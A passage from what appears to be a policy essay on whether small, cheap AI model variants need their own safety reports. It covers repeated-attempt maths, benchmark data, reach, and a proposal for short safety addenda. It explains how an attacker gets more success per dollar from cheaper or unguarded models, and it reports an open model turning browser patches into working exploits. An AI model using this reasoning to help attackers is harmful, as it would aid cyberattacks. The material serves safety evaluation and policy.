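*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports the most cautious result. It multiplied each model's posted price by the number of output tokens the model used on a fixed set of tasks. After adjusting for quality, the researchers couldn't tell whether the price of a completed task had risen or fallen since April 2025. Prices may still have fallen, since the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that offered the best value in that period. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a drop in token prices as an equal drop in the cost of doing something harmful.

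The same capabilities reach personal computers quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open models running on a single gaming graphics card that costs less than $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so these models may lag further behind in ordinary use.

Newer figures support this. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that fits on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best score on one intelligence index rose from 10 to 47, while the memory limit stayed the same. A model with 27 billion parameters scored 46, and its compressed version takes up only 15 gigabytes. These scores are for uncompressed models, and the author estimates that compression usually lowers a score by one to three points.

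Better chips contribute too. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models' accuracy per unit of energy improved 18-fold in 16 months. Model improvements accounted for a factor of 3.0 and hardware improvements for a factor of 5.9.

A developer can't monitor or ban someone who runs an open model at home. Test results for a hosted small variant also give some warning of what people may soon be able to run without any safeguards.

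### Five cheap attempts against one expensive one

As with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, a user can spend the savings from a weaker, cheaper model on more attempts. Suppose a flagship succeeds at a task 10% of the time, and a model at a fifth of the price succeeds 4% of the time. These success rates are invented, but the price gap is real: GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. If each attempt uses the same number of tokens, one attempt with the flagship costs as much as five with the cheaper model. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is

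1 − (1 − 0.04)⁵ ≈ 18.5%

The flagship is two and a half times as likely as the cheaper model to succeed in a single attempt. For the same spending, though, the cheaper model can make more attempts, which makes it almost twice as likely as the flagship to succeed. At that spending, it would match the flagship even if its success rate were only 2.1% per attempt.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the cheaper model has the same chance on every task. The second assumption is usually false. Suppose the model has a 40% chance on one task in ten and no chance on the others. Its average is still 4%, but five attempts now succeed on

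0.1 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 9.2%

of tasks, slightly less than the flagship manages in one.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested how much repeated attempts help models on command-line tasks. Two small open models, with 9 billion parameters each, and a much stronger open model, GLM-5.2, each had 32 attempts at every task. The table shows the share of tasks solved at least once.

| Model | Easier benchmark, 1 attempt | Easier benchmark, 32 attempts | Harder benchmark, 1 attempt | Harder benchmark, 32 attempts |
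|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% | 21.6% | 56.2% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% | 31.5% | 61.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 62.3% | Not given |

With 32 attempts, both small models beat GLM-5.2's single attempt on the easier benchmark, and Tmax-9B almost equalled it on the harder one. Suvarna and colleagues did not compare costs, but current models' prices can differ by more than a factor of 32. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5.

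The results also show that the simple formula can be far off. If Qwen3.5-9B had a 21.6% chance of solving each task in the harder benchmark, it would have solved 99.96% of them within 32 attempts per task, but it solved only 56.2%. Each attempt started in a fresh environment, so one failure couldn't cause the next, and the shortfall must come from tasks that the model rarely or never solves.

Extra attempts also help less as problems get harder. In *GSM-Infinite* (2025), a study of mathematical problems of increasing complexity, repeated attempts improved results most on the simplest problems, and each additional gain of the same size required exponentially more attempts. Someone using a small model can't rely on more attempts alone to do something far beyond the model's ability.

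Varying the prompt between attempts can make the attempts less alike. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) found that this helped weaker models more than stronger ones on coding problems. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own work was less effective. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested seven more elaborate methods on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and none beat plain repeated attempts that used the same number of tokens. A safety tester with a limited budget should therefore probably start with repeated attempts.

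### Why the answer has to be checkable

Five attempts are more useful than one only if the user can recognise the one that worked, and small models are poor at this. Suvarna and colleagues had each model pick the most promising of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at each task. On the harder benchmark, a perfect judge would have picked a working solution for 56.2% of the tasks. Qwen3.5-9B picked one for 35.8%, and GLM-5.2 for 44.0%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of the attempts as successes.

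A model's price matters more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. An attacker can run an exploit on a test machine and see at once whether it works. Checking a laboratory procedure takes materials, skill and time, so a longer list of possible procedures may not help a novice much.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. If most of that was spent on running the model, an attacker could be better off with a cheaper model that succeeds slightly less often.

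A developer can allow for this by comparing models at equal cost as well as on a single attempt, as someone choosing a model for ordinary work would. For example, *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model six or seven attempts in the time a 32-billion-parameter model took for one.

Price would still be a poor trigger for a report. The developer sets it, can change it at any time and may lower it because chips have become cheaper, so a rule based on price would require a new report on a model that had not changed. Token prices also don't reflect how many tokens a task takes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found input prices ranging from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, so a cut-off would be hard to choose. Price is more useful for deciding how many attempts a test should allow.

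### Reach

Ordinary harm rises with the number of users, which is the best argument for publishing full content-safety results on models like GPT-4.1 mini. If a small variant has 20 times as many users as the flagship and they use it in similar ways, it will give more harmful answers in total unless its failure rate is at most a twentieth of the flagship's.

The EU's AI Act already treats reach as a factor in designating a model as a systemic risk. The criteria include the number of registered users, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a developer has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

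Reach is a poor guide to severe risks other than manipulation, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause severe harm. A restricted tool such as Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber can be more dangerous than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

A developer doesn't know on release day how many people will use a model, and may never know. A company that buys access through the API may serve millions of people the developer can't count, and nobody can count everyone who runs an open model. But the developer does know its own plans, so a rule could apply when it makes a model the default in a free product, which is easy to verify and happens on a definite date.

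### The case against separate reports

The most obvious objection is that outside experts and laboratory studies are expensive and testing takes a lot of time. Red-teaming the GPT-5 family took more than 5,000 hours. Few people can do this work, so testing a cheap variant may leave them less time for the next flagship, where a new danger is more likely to appear.

Frequent releases make this harder. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash less than three weeks after 3.7 Flash. METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on a single subject, which would have taken up most of the time between those two Flash releases. If every release needed that much outside testing, developers would have to release less often or give testers less time with each model.

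Delaying a release can also cause harm. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better on OpenAI's safety test of computer use than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced. If OpenAI had delayed it by a month to complete a longer report, customers would have used the less safe model for a month longer.

Longer reports don't necessarily inform readers better. If a developer published a report as long as Claude Opus 4.8's for each of five related models, most of the text would be the same, and a reader could easily miss the one result that had changed, which would also make it easy for a company to hide a bad result.

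For severe risks, the strongest objection is that a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is public. An attacker will choose whichever available model gives the best chance of success for the money. A new variant therefore adds danger only if some attacker would do better with it than with any existing model, because it is more capable, cheaper for the same result or less well protected. If an equally capable open model is already available, weak safeguards on the new variant may add little danger.

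This argument is sound if its conditions hold, but a developer needs evidence that they do. In the invented example, the cheaper model adds danger if it has the same 4% chance of success on every task, and adds none if its successes are concentrated on one task in ten. A developer can't use general benchmarks to tell which is true. The argument also doesn't cover ordinary failures.

### A short addendum with direct tests

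Most of these objections apply to a full report that takes months to prepare. A developer could instead publish a short addendum to the flagship's report. The addendum would include complete content-safety results for the new model and direct tests of the severe risks where the flagship is close to a threshold. For the remaining risks, the developer could rely on the flagship's results and explain why they still apply.

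Parts of this approach already exist. OpenAI published an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, as Anthropic had done for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2024. Google ran extra cyber tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. The safety part of the Code of Practice includes a more formal version in its test for related models. Anthropic's current policy has a similar procedure for models that are not its most capable.

The addendum would cost much less than a full report because most of the tests can be automated, as Anthropic's severe-risk tests of Haiku 4.5 were. In cybersecurity tests, the developer could also give the small model as many attempts as the flagship's budget would buy. The developer would then need experts only if the small model came close to a threshold or beat the flagship on a relevant test.

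Automated tests can miss some abilities, so a small model's low score should count for less when the flagship is already near the threshold. In biology, expert testing is expensive and automated questions cover only part of the task, so a developer could give the small model the flagship's safeguards instead of relying on its score.

A series of addenda can also hide a gradual decline like the one in OpenAI's Instant models. An addendum should therefore compare the new model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model that had a full assessment. It should also give the actual failure rates, which Google's Flash cards leave out.
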